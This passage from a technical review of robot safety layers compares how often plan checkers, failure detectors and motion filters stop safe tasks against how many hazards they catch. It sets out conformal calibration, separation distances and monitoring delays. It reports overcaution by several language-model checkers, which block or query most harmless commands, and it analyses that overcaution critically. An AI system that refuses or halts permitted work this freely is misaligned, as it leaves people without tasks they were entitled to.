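| Poex | 39.1% | 74.9% |
| ThinkSafe | 24.1% | 7.6% |

RoboSafe and ThinkSafe prevented a similar share of the unsafe tasks, but RoboSafe reduced success on safe tasks by seven percentage points and ThinkSafe reduced it by 72. Frequent refusals do not guarantee safety, since Poex lost more than half of the safe tasks and still let three quarters of the unsafe ones through.

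ThinkSafe made the robot less safe on longer tasks with rules about the order of steps. The robot's plans followed the rules in 10% of these tasks without a checker, 6% with ThinkSafe and 36.7% with RoboSafe. *RoboSafe* attributes ThinkSafe's result to wrongly blocked steps, any one of which can make a long task fail.

### Authorize, ask or reject

Some commands are neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe. "Bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom" is fine if the bottle contains water and the person is an adult, but the command specifies neither. A checker that can only accept or refuse has to choose without this information. SafeGate, which Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) present in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, can also request clarification.

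A language model first looks for hazards in the command itself, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving. For each of these, it considers physical injury, distress, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and dangers that the finished task would leave behind. The software then matches every hazard to a template that lists the conditions for preventing it. A fixed set of rules makes the decision, and the first one that applies wins:

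- If a severe hazard cannot be prevented, reject the command.
- If it is unclear whether a severe hazard can be prevented, ask the user.
- If a hazard has no template, stop until someone writes one.
- If a fact that is critical to safety is missing, or the model is unsure about a critical hazard, ask the user.
- Otherwise, authorize the command.

The third rule is an obvious source of false stops. It has no minimum severity, so even a trivial hazard halts the task if the library has no template for it.

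Obi and colleagues tested the gate on commands that experts had labelled safe, unsafe or ambiguous. They compared it with RoboGuard, two general-purpose models that judged each command directly, and SELP, a planner that checks plans against constraints taken from the command. In the table, a question counts as a block because the robot doesn't start the task.

| Checker | Safe commands blocked (of 83) | Unsafe commands authorized (of 100) | Ambiguous commands queried |
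|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 6 | 0 | 28.3% |
| SELP | 12 | 26 | cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 21 | 39 | cannot ask |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 0 | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73 | 0 | 71.7% |

RoboGuard blocked a quarter of the safe commands on this benchmark, after blocking none of the ten in its own test. A ten-task test could have missed a rate this high. The comparison isn't quite fair to RoboGuard, though, because its three rules were written for a robot that drives and inspects things, while these commands also included handling objects and assisting people. The team behind SafeGate also built the benchmark.

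SafeGate makes few false stops, but it also asks too seldom about ambiguous commands. It asked in little more than a quarter of those cases, while GPT-4o asked in nine out of ten but also asked too often about safe commands. Both general-purpose models are old by now, so current ones may be better at telling safe commands from ambiguous ones.

The six blocked commands also understate how often the whole system would stop, because this test covered only the decision before planning. SafeGate later checks the plan, rejects the task if repeated repairs fail, and monitors the execution. After a single violation, the monitor refuses every further action. Obi and colleagues don't report how often these stages stop a safe task. All 30 of their simulated scenes were hazardous, so a checker that blocks everything would have had a perfect score.

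### The price of a question

KnowNo, from *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), was an early system that let a language-model planner ask for help when it was uncertain. Suppose a user says "bring me the cup" and there are two cups on the table. The planner lists possible next steps and gives each a probability, and KnowNo discards those below a threshold. The robot carries out the remaining option, or asks a person to choose if there are several.

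Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses past cases to set the threshold so that the right option stays on the list with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It doesn't limit how often the robot asks questions. Raising the probability to 99% requires a lower threshold, which leaves more options on the list and leads to more questions.

The drawback of this design is that people have to answer the robot's questions. The help rate is the share of steps or tasks in which the robot asks one. If a robot asks at one step in ten, independently each time, about 65% of its ten-step tasks will include at least one question. In SafeGate's test, the help rate on safe commands was 4.8% for SafeGate, 48.2% for GPT-4o and 79.5% for Gemini. At those rates, a household that gives fifty harmless commands a day would have to answer two or three questions from SafeGate, about 24 from GPT-4o and about 40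 from Gemini. A question is still better than a refusal if someone is there to answer it, because the task can go ahead.

### Scores that should rise before a failure

Even a sensible plan can fail when the gripper misses a handle or a cup slips. Failure detectors raise an alarm when a score crosses a threshold, and they differ mainly in what that score measures.

The simplest way to detect failures is to measure how unfamiliar the scene is. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs. Its best-performing score comes from a network that learns to turn observations from these runs into random noise with a standard bell-shaped distribution. The score is the squared length of the network's output, which tends to be improbably large when an observation is unfamiliar.

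Detectors that flag unfamiliar scenes spare engineers the work of collecting failures, but unfamiliar scenes don't always lead to failure. In one test, a robot that had learned to wipe up spills with white and gray towels was given a green one. It usually failed but sometimes succeeded, so stopping it every time would have caused some false stops.

*SAFE* (2025) reads the internal activations of a vision-language-action model (VLA), which are the values its network computes before producing an action. It trains a small second network on successful and failed runs of several tasks to recognize activations that precede failure. The extra computation takes less than a millisecond. The detector is intended to work on tasks it wasn't trained on, since VLAs are supposed to take on new tasks.

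*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a detector that predicts failure only when two signs appear together, one of which is an unfamiliar scene. To recognize unfamiliar scenes, FIPER uses a network trained to imitate a second network with fixed random weights. The training uses only scenes from successful runs, so a poor imitation indicates that the current scene is new.

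The other sign is indecision. FIPER asks the policy for many possible motions from the same image, divides the space around the hand into cells, and computes the entropy

*E* = −Σ *p*_c log₂ *p*_c

where *p*_c is the share of sampled positions in cell *c*. It does this for each future moment and adds up the results. If half of the motions pass to the left of an obstacle and half to the right, in two tight bundles, the entropy at a given moment is 1 bit. If they scatter evenly over 16 cells, it is 4 bits. A simpler measure of spread, such as the variance, would mistake the two clear options for confusion and could raise a false alarm.

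### How calibration bounds false alarms

All three detectors set their thresholds with conformal prediction, but here it bounds false alarms. The simplest version uses one number per run. Let *s*_i(*t*) be the score at time *t* in the *i*-th of *n* successful runs that were set aside for calibration, and let δ be the false-alarm rate that the engineers will accept. They compute

*M*_i = max over *t* of *s*_i(*t*)

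*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

and use the *k*-th smallest of the *M*_i as the threshold. Then

P( a new successful run ever exceeds the threshold ) ≤ δ

The proof uses the fact that if the new run comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 ranks. With 50 calibration runs and δ = 10%, *k* is 46. The new run causes a false alarm only if its highest score exceeds the 46th-lowest from the calibration runs, which has a probability of 5/51, or 9.8%.

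Scores often rise and fall predictably during a task, so a constant threshold may be too strict in one phase and too lax in another. Xu and colleagues therefore set the threshold at each point in the task to the average score of successful runs plus a margin. The same ranking argument applies to each run's largest deviation from that average. *SAFE* and FIPER can also use such thresholds.

FIPER's two scores each have the same bound, δ, on their false-alarm rate. If both scores must exceed their thresholds to trigger an alarm, every false alarm by the pair is also a false alarm by the indecision score, so the pair can't produce more false alarms than that score alone. If either score were enough, the bound would weaken to 2δ.

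The bound does not guarantee that a detector catches failures, since a detector that never raises an alarm satisfies it. It also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. In the example with 50 runs, the actual false-alarm rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of about four percentage points.

With *n* successful runs, δ can be no lower than 1/(*n* + 1), because *k* must not exceed *n*. Römer and colleagues had 50 successful runs for each simulated task but only 10 for each real one. With 10 runs, no threshold can guarantee a false-alarm rate below 9%, and guaranteeing a rate of 0.1% takes 999 runs. They also trained and calibrated on the same runs, although the proof strictly requires separate ones.

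The most serious limit is that new runs must come from the same conditions as earlier ones. A robot routinely violates this requirement when it encounters new objects, rooms and tasks.

### Measured false alarms and warning times

*SAFE* set its detector's thresholds using tasks the detector had been trained on, then tested it on new tasks. On three of five benchmarks, the false alarm rate exceeded the limit that the calibration was supposed to guarantee.

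The scores themselves also separated failed runs from successful ones less well on new tasks. A common measure is the probability that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one, where 50% is chance. On a real arm, this probability was 87% on familiar tasks and 64% on new ones for the better of SAFE's two versions. In simulation it fell only from 81% to 78%. *SAFE* suggests that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

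Römer and colleagues report both kinds of error for six versions of FIPER. The table gives averages over three simulated and two real tasks. The warning time is when the detector caught a failure, on average, as a share of the longest episode's length.

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
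| Both scores | Band around the average | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores | Separate for each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either score | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either score | Band around the average | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| Either score | Separate for each moment | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The team averaged these results over values of δ from 1% to 10%. With both scores required, the first two thresholds should have kept false alarms below 5.5% on average, but the measured rates were 13% and 16%. The guarantee does not cover changed conditions, such as blocks of a different size or a rope lying at a different angle, and most test runs used them. Römer and colleagues prefer the third version because it detects 91% of failures and does so earlier. That version has no guarantee because it limits false alarms at each moment separately, not over a whole run. It stopped more than a third of the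 runs that would have succeeded.

Earlier warnings thus came with more false alarms. The way a detector combines scores over time creates a similar trade-off. When Römer and colleagues made a detector judge each moment on its own, it flagged most successful runs. Adding up the scores from the start of the run improved accuracy but delayed the alarms, because the detector then recognized failures largely by their length. FIPER adds up only the most recent scores.

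Run length can also make a detector look better than it is. In many simulators, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed runs continue until time runs out, so length alone would separate the two perfectly. For simulators that stopped early, SAFE's tests avoided this by cutting all runs of a task to the same length.

In one simulated benchmark, with δ set to 15%, SAFE predicted 40% of the failures after just the first time step. Stopping at that point wastes almost no work and is unlikely to leave the robot holding anything, so a false alarm then does less harm than one in the middle of a task. Other failures had no warning signs because the robot was doing well and ran out of time, and halting it just before the deadline would have gained nothing.

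The newest of these detectors raised no false alarms in use, but the test was small. Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *RoboMonitor*, trained a vision-language model to recognize from camera images which phase of a task the robot is in, whether something has failed and whether the task is complete. An alarm starts a prepared recovery, such as a new attempt at the grasp, so a false alarm would be less disruptive than a full stop.

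On a real two-armed robot that packed reels into a box, RoboMonitor detected 15 of 18 failures in 40 trials. In a simulated sorting task, it detected 11 of 12, also in 40 trials. It never triggered a needless recovery in these 80 trials, but the true rate of such false alarms could still be as high as 3.7% of trials.

Ajith and colleagues found worse results in a harder test on recorded runs. They measured average precision, roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over all detection levels. Average precision for failures was 46% after training on 52 labelled runs and 72% after training on 100. The recordings included many botched and irregular runs by design, which may partly explain the worse results.

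According to the same study, a model may raise false alarms because its judgments flicker from one image to the next. A model trained to judge only the latest image in each sequence wrongly predicted a change of phase between 15% of neighbouring images. When training supervised every image and penalized inconsistent answers, that rate fell to 5%, and average precision for failures rose from 30% to 46%. Ajith and colleagues leave conformal calibration to future work, so RoboMonitor has no guaranteed limit on its false alarms.

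### Many checks and few hazards

Like an intervention rate, a false-alarm rate can refer to single checks or to whole episodes. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm in only 0.1% of its checks. At 15 checks a second, a 30-second task involves 450 checks. If they are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

so the detector stops more than a third of all safe episodes. To bring this down to 1%, it could afford only one false alarm in about 45,000 checks.

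Real checks are not independent, because two images taken a fifteenth of a second apart look almost the same. If the score stays high for a while after it rises, the false alarms cluster in fewer episodes, and the rate per episode is lower than 36%. We can't tell how much lower from the rate per check. Calibrating on the highest score of each run bounds the rate per episode, however dependent the checks are.

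How many alarms are correct depends on how common the danger is. Take a detector that catches 95% of hazardous episodes and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe ones, and suppose one episode in 1,000 is hazardous. Out of 100,000 episodes, 100 are hazardous, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also stops 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones. The share of correct alarms is

95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

There are about 53 false alarms for each real one. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, and a conformal guarantee at that level requires roughly a thousand successful runs to calibrate.

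When a policy fails half the time, 95% of the same detector's alarms are correct. VLAs often fail this much on new tasks, where *SAFE* puts typical success rates at 30% to 60%.

Plan checkers can look better in tests than in use for the same reason. In SafeGate's test, 94% of the blocked commands were unsafe, but so were more than half of all the commands that were clearly safe or unsafe. If only one command in 1,000 were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, about 1.4% of the blocked commands would be unsafe.

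### Setting the threshold by cost

A detector can still be worth having if most of its alarms are false, provided that a missed hazard costs far more than a false stop. Let *p* be the probability that continuing leads to harm, given everything the monitor has observed. Let *C*_stop be the cost of a false stop and *C*_miss the additional cost of a hazard that the monitor misses instead of catching. Stopping is the cheaper choice if

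*p* · *C*_miss > (1 − *p*) · *C*_stop

which is the same as

*p* > *C*_stop / (*C*_stop + *C*_miss)

Suppose a false stop wastes one minute of someone's time. If the robot might drop a sponge and picking it up takes two minutes, the robot should stop only when a drop is more than 33% likely. For a glass that would take half an hour to clean up and replace, the threshold is about 3%. If people would accept 10,000 minutes of interruptions to prevent one scald, a robot carrying boiling water should stop when the probability of a scald reaches 0.01%. A single threshold for all three would stop the robot far too often with the sponge or far too rarely with the water.

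Most detectors produce scores and not probabilities, so engineers have to work with measured error rates. Let π be the share of episodes that are hazardous, *D* the share of these that the detector catches in time, and *F* its false-alarm rate per episode. The average cost of errors is

π(1 − *D*) · *C*_miss + (1 − π)*F* · *C*_stop

and the best threshold is the one that makes this sum smallest. The detector with 95% detection and 5% false alarms, for instance, is better than none at one hazard in 1,000 episodes if a miss costs more than about 53 false stops. That may be true of scalds but not of dropped sponges.

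The studies of failure detectors don't choose δ this way. Römer and colleagues average over ten values because they consider no single value generally best. *SAFE* argues that a missed failure can be much more catastrophic than a false alarm in safety-critical settings, but it doesn't quantify the harm of either.

Several studies also don't publish the false-alarm rate needed for the calculation. *SAFE* shows it only as curves. Ajith and colleagues count needless recoveries during live runs, but the average precision they report for recorded runs can't be converted into a rate of false stops. *RoboSafe* gives the success rate on safe tasks without separating blocked tasks from those that failed for other reasons, and its demonstration on a real arm included only two tasks, both unsafe. SafeGate's checks during planning and execution have no published false-stop rate either.

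In FIPER, when an alarm requires both scores, replacing the band with a separate threshold for each moment raises detection from 72% to 91% and false alarms from 16% to 35%, an increase of 19 percentage points in each. The usual summary measure, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs left alone, is 78% for both settings. The choice between them therefore depends on how often the robot fails and how much harm a miss does compared with a false stop. If half of all episodes fail, the more sensitive threshold is better whenever a miss does more harm than a false stop. If one in 1,000 fails, a miss has to do more than 999 times as much harm. This comparison leaves out the value of earlier warnings, which also favours the sensitive threshold when a person or a controller can use the extra time.

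## Time limits on monitoring

An early warning is less useful if the monitor is slow to select a response, because the robot and the people near it keep moving while the monitor computes. To remain safe, the monitor has to allow for the worst-case movement during this delay and intervene at a greater distance. Industrial safety standards contain a formula for this extra margin.

### The protective separation distance

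The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, which ISO (2016), the international standards body, published. The robot may keep moving while the person is farther away than the protective separation distance, which leaves just enough room for the robot to stop before the two meet. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives it as

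*S*_p = *S*_h + *S*_r + *S*_s + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*_r

- *S*_h: how far the person moves before the robot has stopped.
- *S*_r: how far the robot moves before it starts to brake.
- *S*_s: how far the robot moves while braking.
- *C*: how far a hand or other body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- *Z*_d: the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- *Z*_r: the uncertainty in the robot's own position. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* treats this as negligible, at about 0.1 mm.

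Suppose the person walks towards the robot at speed *v*_h and the robot moves towards the person at *v*_r. If the system takes *T*_r to react and the robot then brakes evenly for *T*_s, the first three terms are

*S*_h = *v*_h(*T*_r + *T*_s), *S*_r = *v*_r*T*_r, *S*_s = *v*_r*T*_s/2

The required distance includes how far the person and the robot each travel during the reaction time, so each second of delay adds their combined speed, *v*_h + *v*_r. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), the related standard ISO 13855 sets the speed of a walking person at 1.6 m/s. If the robot approaches at 0.5 m/s, the two get 21 cm closer in every 100 ms of delay. If the robot could not brake until a two-second check had finished, the required distance would grow by 4.2 m.

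Engineers can also solve the formula for the robot's speed, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does. With *a* for the robot's deceleration, *S* for the current separation and *C* now standing for all the allowances together, the highest safe speed is

*v*_max = √( *v*_h² + (*aT*_r)² + 2*a*(*S* − *C*) ) − *aT*_r − *v*_h

The table applies both versions to an arm that brakes at 5 m/s² and leaves out the allowances.

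| Reaction time | Separation needed at 0.5 m/s | Highest speed with the person 1 m away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.40 m | 1.48 m/s |
| 0.3 s | 0.82 m | 0.75 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 1.24 m | 0.24 m/s |
| 2 s | 4.39 m | must stand still |

A circle of radius 0.40 m covers half a square metre, while one of radius 4.39 m covers 60 square metres, about the size of a small flat. With the two-second check, a household robot would have to stop or slow down whenever anyone was in the same room. Nearly all of these interruptions would be unnecessary, because the formula assumes the person walks straight at the robot.

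The robot can slow down gradually before it stops. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which the robot's speed falls steadily between an outer warning boundary and an inner protective boundary, where it stops. A slower monitor pushes the inner boundary outwards, so the robot spends more of its time slowed or stopped.

A CBF can account for delay in the same way. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026), *h* depends on the smallest distance there would be between the robot and the person if the robot kept its speed for the reaction time and then braked while the person kept approaching. A longer reaction time or weaker brakes therefore shrink the safe set.

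When the monitor is fast and people rarely come close, the lost production time can be small. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put a two-armed robot with learned controllers on a motor production line without a fence. A neural network monitored the surroundings through a laser scanner, and the robot slowed or stopped when someone came near. Not counting these interruptions, a motor took 159 seconds on average. The robot made 108 motors in about 5 hours and 10 minutes, or one every 172 seconds, so safety pauses, slowdowns and loading together added about 13 seconds per motor. A worker needed to load or remove parts only every 12 to 15 minutes.

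The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot cells, incorporates the requirements of the 2016 specification (ISO, 2025). The separation distance now has its own binding annex. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, note that the companion standard for the robot itself excludes household consumer products and service robots that interact with the public. Household robots are therefore outside its scope, even though people and robots approach each other just as fast in a kitchen as in an industrial cell.

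The formula uses worst-case reaction and stopping times. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that functional safety standards require engineers to count the longest time the software could take and to consider hardware faults. A humanoid's stopping time depends on its balance software and on where it is in its stride, so *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* uses the longest stop measured. If that were one second, *S*_h would include 1.6 m for the stop alone.

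### How long the checks take

On the real arm that Hu and colleagues used, the low-level controller ran 1,000 times a second and the VLA ran 15 times a second. A filter therefore has one millisecond to check each motor command, or 67 milliseconds to check each VLA action.

Hu and colleagues timed their filter AEGIS, Römer and colleagues timed the braking filter PACS and its CBF baseline, and Nakamura and colleagues timed the learned filter LatentCBF. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) reported the language-model times in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*. They ran the smaller models on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough for a drone to carry, and queried the larger ones over the internet. The last column of the table shows how far the gap closes during each of these times at 2.1 m/s, the combined speed from the example.

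| Computation | Time | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, one safety check | 0.20 ms | 0.4 mm |
| AEGIS, one correction | 0.356 ms | 0.7 mm |
| CBF baseline for PACS | 0.64 ms | 1.3 mm |
| PACS, new trajectory | about 5 ms | 1 cm |
| LatentCBF, 7,600 candidate actions | 9.6 ms | 2 cm |
| Object detection and small language model, on board | 53 ms | 11 cm |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters, on board | 320 ms | 67 cm |
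| GPT-3.5 Turbo with step-by-step reasoning, online | 3.1 s | 6.5 m |
| GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, online | 18.9 s | 40 m |

Computing time hardly matters for the motion filters. PACS computes three times as fast as its CBF baseline, but the robot moves less than a millimetre in the time saved, so this cannot explain why robots complete so many more tasks with PACS. Hu and colleagues report that AEGIS takes up less than 2% of each control cycle.

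However, that figure can only cover the correction, not the slower steps that identify and locate the obstacle. The filter can respond within a millisecond to an obstacle that has already been located, but it cannot respond to a new one until those steps run again.

The language models in the table are old, and current ones may well answer faster. But even a tenfold speed-up would reduce GPT-3.5's delay only to 0.31 seconds, during which the robot would still travel 65 cm. Online response times also vary. GPT-3.5's had a standard deviation of 0.85 seconds, so an engineer who allows for three standard deviations above the average must plan for a delay of 5.7 seconds, or almost 12 m of travel.

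The same delay does much less harm before the robot starts moving, because the robot stands still during a three-second check. If the checker reviews every step separately, though, the waits add up to half a minute for a ten-step plan.

A model that has no time to reason may be more cautious, so answering faster does not always help. Sinha and colleagues gave language models descriptions of unusual scenes, both dangerous and harmless, that an air taxi might encounter. When GPT-3.5 had to answer immediately, it called for a fallback in 54% of the harmless scenes. Reasoning step by step first reduced that to 28%, but it also reduced the share of dangerous scenes recognized from 97% to 82%. Reasoning had the opposite effect on GPT-4, raising the share of dangerous scenes recognized from 65% to 89% and the false alarm rate from 6% to 10%.

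### A fast detector and a slow reasoner

AESOP, a system by Sinha and colleagues, uses a fast detector only to decide whether a scene is unusual. If it is, the detector starts a slower language model that works out whether the scene is dangerous. While the model runs, the robot moves so that its fallbacks remain possible.

The fast detector compares the current scene with the robot's past experience. Software lists the visible objects in words, and a small language model turns this text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Let *e*_t be the embedding of the current scene and *e*_1, …, *e*_N those of ordinary scenes from earlier operation. In its simplest form, the score is

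*s* = −max over *i* of ( *e*_i · *e*_t ) / ( ‖*e*_i‖ ‖*e*_t‖ )

which is high when no earlier scene resembles the current one. In the tests, Sinha and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of the ordinary scenes fell below it. About one ordinary scene in twenty therefore still counts as unusual.

The slow reasoner receives the description of the scene and a list of fallbacks, such as landing in a field or hovering in a holding zone. It either tells the robot to continue or chooses one of them. Its answer is useful only if the chosen fallback is still possible when the answer arrives. At every step, the planner therefore computes one trajectory for the task and one for each fallback *i*, which has to end in that fallback's safe region within *T* steps. If the reasoner needs at most *K* steps, the commands *u* must satisfy two conditions:

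*u*ⁱ(*t*) = *u*⁰(*t*) for every fallback *i*

*u*ⁱ(*t* + *k*) = *u*ʲ(*t* + *k*) for all fallbacks *i*, *j* and *k* = 0, …, *K*

The superscript 0 marks the task trajectory. Under the first condition, the robot's next move on the task is also the first move of every fallback, so the robot never has to give up a fallback to make progress. The second condition requires all the fallbacks to begin with the same *K* steps, so the robot can fly those steps without knowing which fallback the reasoner will choose.

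Sinha and colleagues prove that if at least one fallback is possible at the start, at least one always remains possible. If the reasoner chooses a fallback, the robot reaches its safe region within *T* + 1 steps of the alarm. The proof assumes that the reasoner never takes more than *K* steps to answer.

Tests of the planner covered 500 simulated scenarios with a delivery drone and allowed 1.5 seconds for the language model and four seconds for the whole manoeuvre. In every scenario, the drone reached the fallback region the model chose. A planner that prepared fallbacks but ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that began planning only after the danger was known succeeded in 15%. All three planners relied on the same kind of verdict, so the difference came from how the drone moved before it arrived.

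A real drone then had to land on a red box. When another drone occupied the box, the landing drone diverted to a blue one. In another test, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the fast detector, but the language model classified it as harmless and the drone landed as planned. A monitor that used only the fast detector and stopped at every alarm would have aborted this landing.

### What it costs to keep fallbacks open

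During the shared stretch, the simulated drone slowed down and descended, and it could fly only where all the fallbacks remained within reach. Suppose two landing sites are 10 m apart and the drone has four seconds in total, flying at up to 2.5 m/s. If the reasoner takes 1.5 seconds, the drone can cover 6.25 m in the remaining 2.5 seconds, ignoring acceleration time. It must therefore be within 6.25 m of both sites when the reasoner finishes, which confines it to an area 2.5 m wide around the midpoint. If the reasoner takes two seconds, the drone must be exactly at the midpoint, and with any longer delay it has to give up one of the sites. AESOP's planner drops fallbacks that it can't keep open together, so a slow reasoner has fewer options to choose from.

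How much speed the robot loses depends on what it does while it waits. The earlier car can slow by one metre per second every second. If it can see eight metres ahead and starts braking as soon as the fast detector raises an alarm, its speed limit is still 4 m/s. If it instead keeps its speed until the reasoner returns a result, a delay of 1.5 seconds lowers the limit to 2.8 m/s, because the car must be able to stop in the distance that remains. At that speed, 100 m takes 36 seconds instead of 25.

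Braking during the wait costs time only when there is an alarm. If the alarm turns out to be false and the car then speeds up again at the same rate, it loses

*aK*²/*v*

seconds, where *a* is now the car's braking rate, *K* the delay in seconds and *v* its normal speed. For a delay of 1.5 seconds this is about 0.6 seconds, so slowing down at each alarm is the faster method unless the car has around 20 false alarms every 100 m. The loss grows with the square of the delay, to 2.4 seconds for a delay of 3.1. This comparison assumes that the fast detector notices every hazard. If it misses one, the slow reasoner never starts, and the faster car has less time to react in some other way.

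The number of false alarms depends on how the detector represents scenes. On simulated roads, a version of the detector that compared camera images directly flagged 5% of ordinary scenes. When its stored images came only from routes where nothing unusual appeared, it flagged 57% of ordinary scenes on the other routes, often just because a street looked slightly different. A robot with this detector would move slowly much of the time in unfamiliar surroundings. Sinha and colleagues found that the versions based on descriptions in words did not have this problem.

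### While a check is pending

A safety check does not delay a robot if it finishes before the first action that depends on its result. If someone asks for a bottle from the kitchen, the robot can drive there while a language model checks whether the bottle might contain bleach. If the drive takes 20 seconds and the check takes three, the check adds no delay. The robot needs the result only before it hands over the bottle, or before it picks up the bottle if a spill would be dangerous.

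When the next action does depend on the answer, the robot needs a temporary behaviour while it waits. Kim, Chen and colleagues expect a decision gate that uses a large model to lag behind the action gate. They propose that the action gate make conservative adjustments until the decision gate finishes. This extends AESOP's idea to robots that check plans and motions separately, but they proposed it in a position paper and did not measure how much the temporary caution would reduce performance. Like any fallback, the temporary behaviour has to suit the task. For example, an arm pouring hot water has to stop the flow first.

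The temporary behaviour also needs a time limit. In AESOP's simulation the language model had 1.5 seconds, but on the real drone's computer, GPT-4 took almost 19 seconds on average with step-by-step reasoning. That exceeds the four-second planning horizon, so the guarantee would not hold for such a model unless the horizon were much longer. Sinha and colleagues leave two remedies to future work: limiting how many words the model may use to reason, and choosing a fallback automatically when time runs out. San Francisco's power cut showed why the second matters, because Waymo's cars waited for confirmation however long it took.

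Sinha and colleagues also suggest that the detector could learn from the slow reasoner's outputs, so that a harmless scene triggers the reasoner only once. A robot working in one home would then slow down less often over time.

### Corrections and action chunks

Many policies also add a delay because they produce a chunk, a series of future actions computed from a single set of observations. In Römer and colleagues' tests on a real arm, the diffusion policy produced 16 actions at a time. The robot carried out the first six, each lasting 33 ms, and then requested a new chunk. The policy therefore did not react to anything new for 0.2 seconds, during which a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 32 cm. The team also tested a small VLA that produced 50 actions per chunk. The robot again used only six, but carrying out all 50 would have taken 1.65 seconds.

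Chunks also delay the policy's response to the filter. Each action is a change in the joint angles, so if a filter pushes the hand 5 cm to the side during the first action, the other five actions start from the wrong place. The hand then follows roughly the intended path, but 5 cm to the side, and may close beside the cup. The policy can detect the error only when it receives new images.

PACS avoids this by braking along the path of the chunk. In simulation, Römer and colleagues found that planning through the whole chunk, rather than planning a separate trajectory for each action, raised average success from 41% to 69% when the robot could not touch anything and from 44% to 72% when gentle contact was allowed. The usual way of applying such filters to single actions makes the robot either plan to stop after each action, which is slow, or skip some actions, which makes it deviate from the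 intended motion.

A filter that replans the motion can save time. With nobody near the real arm, sorting blocks took 21.7 seconds with PACS and 25.2 seconds when the policy's actions went directly to the controller, with 93% success in both cases. PACS saved time by computing a smoother and faster trajectory through each action chunk.

Whether a chunk delays a safety stop depends on how the software is connected. PACS can brake in the middle of a chunk. If a monitor can stop the robot only when the next chunk begins, the robot may continue for another 0.2 seconds, which adds as much as 42 cm to the separation distance in the example. A chunk of 50 actions carried out in full would add 3.5 m. Requesting new chunks more often shortens this delay, but not below the time the policy needs to compute one, which at 15 chunks a second is the time two actions take.

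## How caution adds up across layers, and how it could be divided

A robot can have a plan checker, a failure detector, a motion filter and a speed limit near people. Any one of them can stop it, so the robot may stop too often even if each layer rarely makes a mistake.

### How false stops and margins add up

Suppose four checks each stop 5% of safe episodes and err independently of one another. An episode runs to the end only if all four let it continue, so the share of safe episodes they stop together is

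1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%

To keep the total at 5%, each check could stop only about 1.3%. Calibrating a conformal guarantee at that level takes almost 80 successful runs, compared with 19 at 5%.

If all four checks erred on the same episodes, they would wrongly stop only 5% of episodes in total, but they would probably also miss the same hazards. Four independent checks that each miss 20% of hazards would together miss only 0.16%, while four copies of one check would still miss 20%. Independent checks therefore catch more hazards together, but their false stops also add up.

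Margins accumulate too. If perception, planning and control each allow 5 cm for their own errors, the robot keeps 15 cm away from everything, and a 20 cm gripper needs a gap of 50 cm. The three errors are unlikely to reach their maximum in the same direction at the same moment. If they are independent, engineers can combine them statistically:

√(5² + 5² + 5²) ≈ 8.7 cm

The gripper then needs a gap of just over 37 cm, but the smaller margin no longer covers the worst case. If no layer's error ever exceeds 5 cm, a margin of 15 cm is always enough, while 8.7 cm fails when large errors all point the same way. If 5 cm instead represents two standard deviations of a bell-shaped error, the combined error towards the obstacle exceeds 8.7 cm about 2.3% of the time and 15 cm about 0.03% of the time. The formula also fails if the errors have a common cause, such as a misaligned camera that affects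 several layers.

*Risk Bounded Nonlinear Robot Motion Planning With Integrated Perception & Control* (2022) describes a robot that carries uncertainty explicitly through perception, planning and control. Its risk limit has to hold for every distribution that fits certain known quantities, such as the mean and variance, rather than only for a bell curve. This can require a large margin. In the example, if engineers know only the mean and variance of the combined error, they need about 28 cm to keep the risk at 2.3%. Treating the layers together therefore saves space only if engineers know enough about the errors.

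*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) observes that developers rarely design foundation-model components with explicit assumptions about how safety properties combine across layers. Without such assumptions, two layers can easily both add a safety margin for the same error.

### A proposal for dividing the caution

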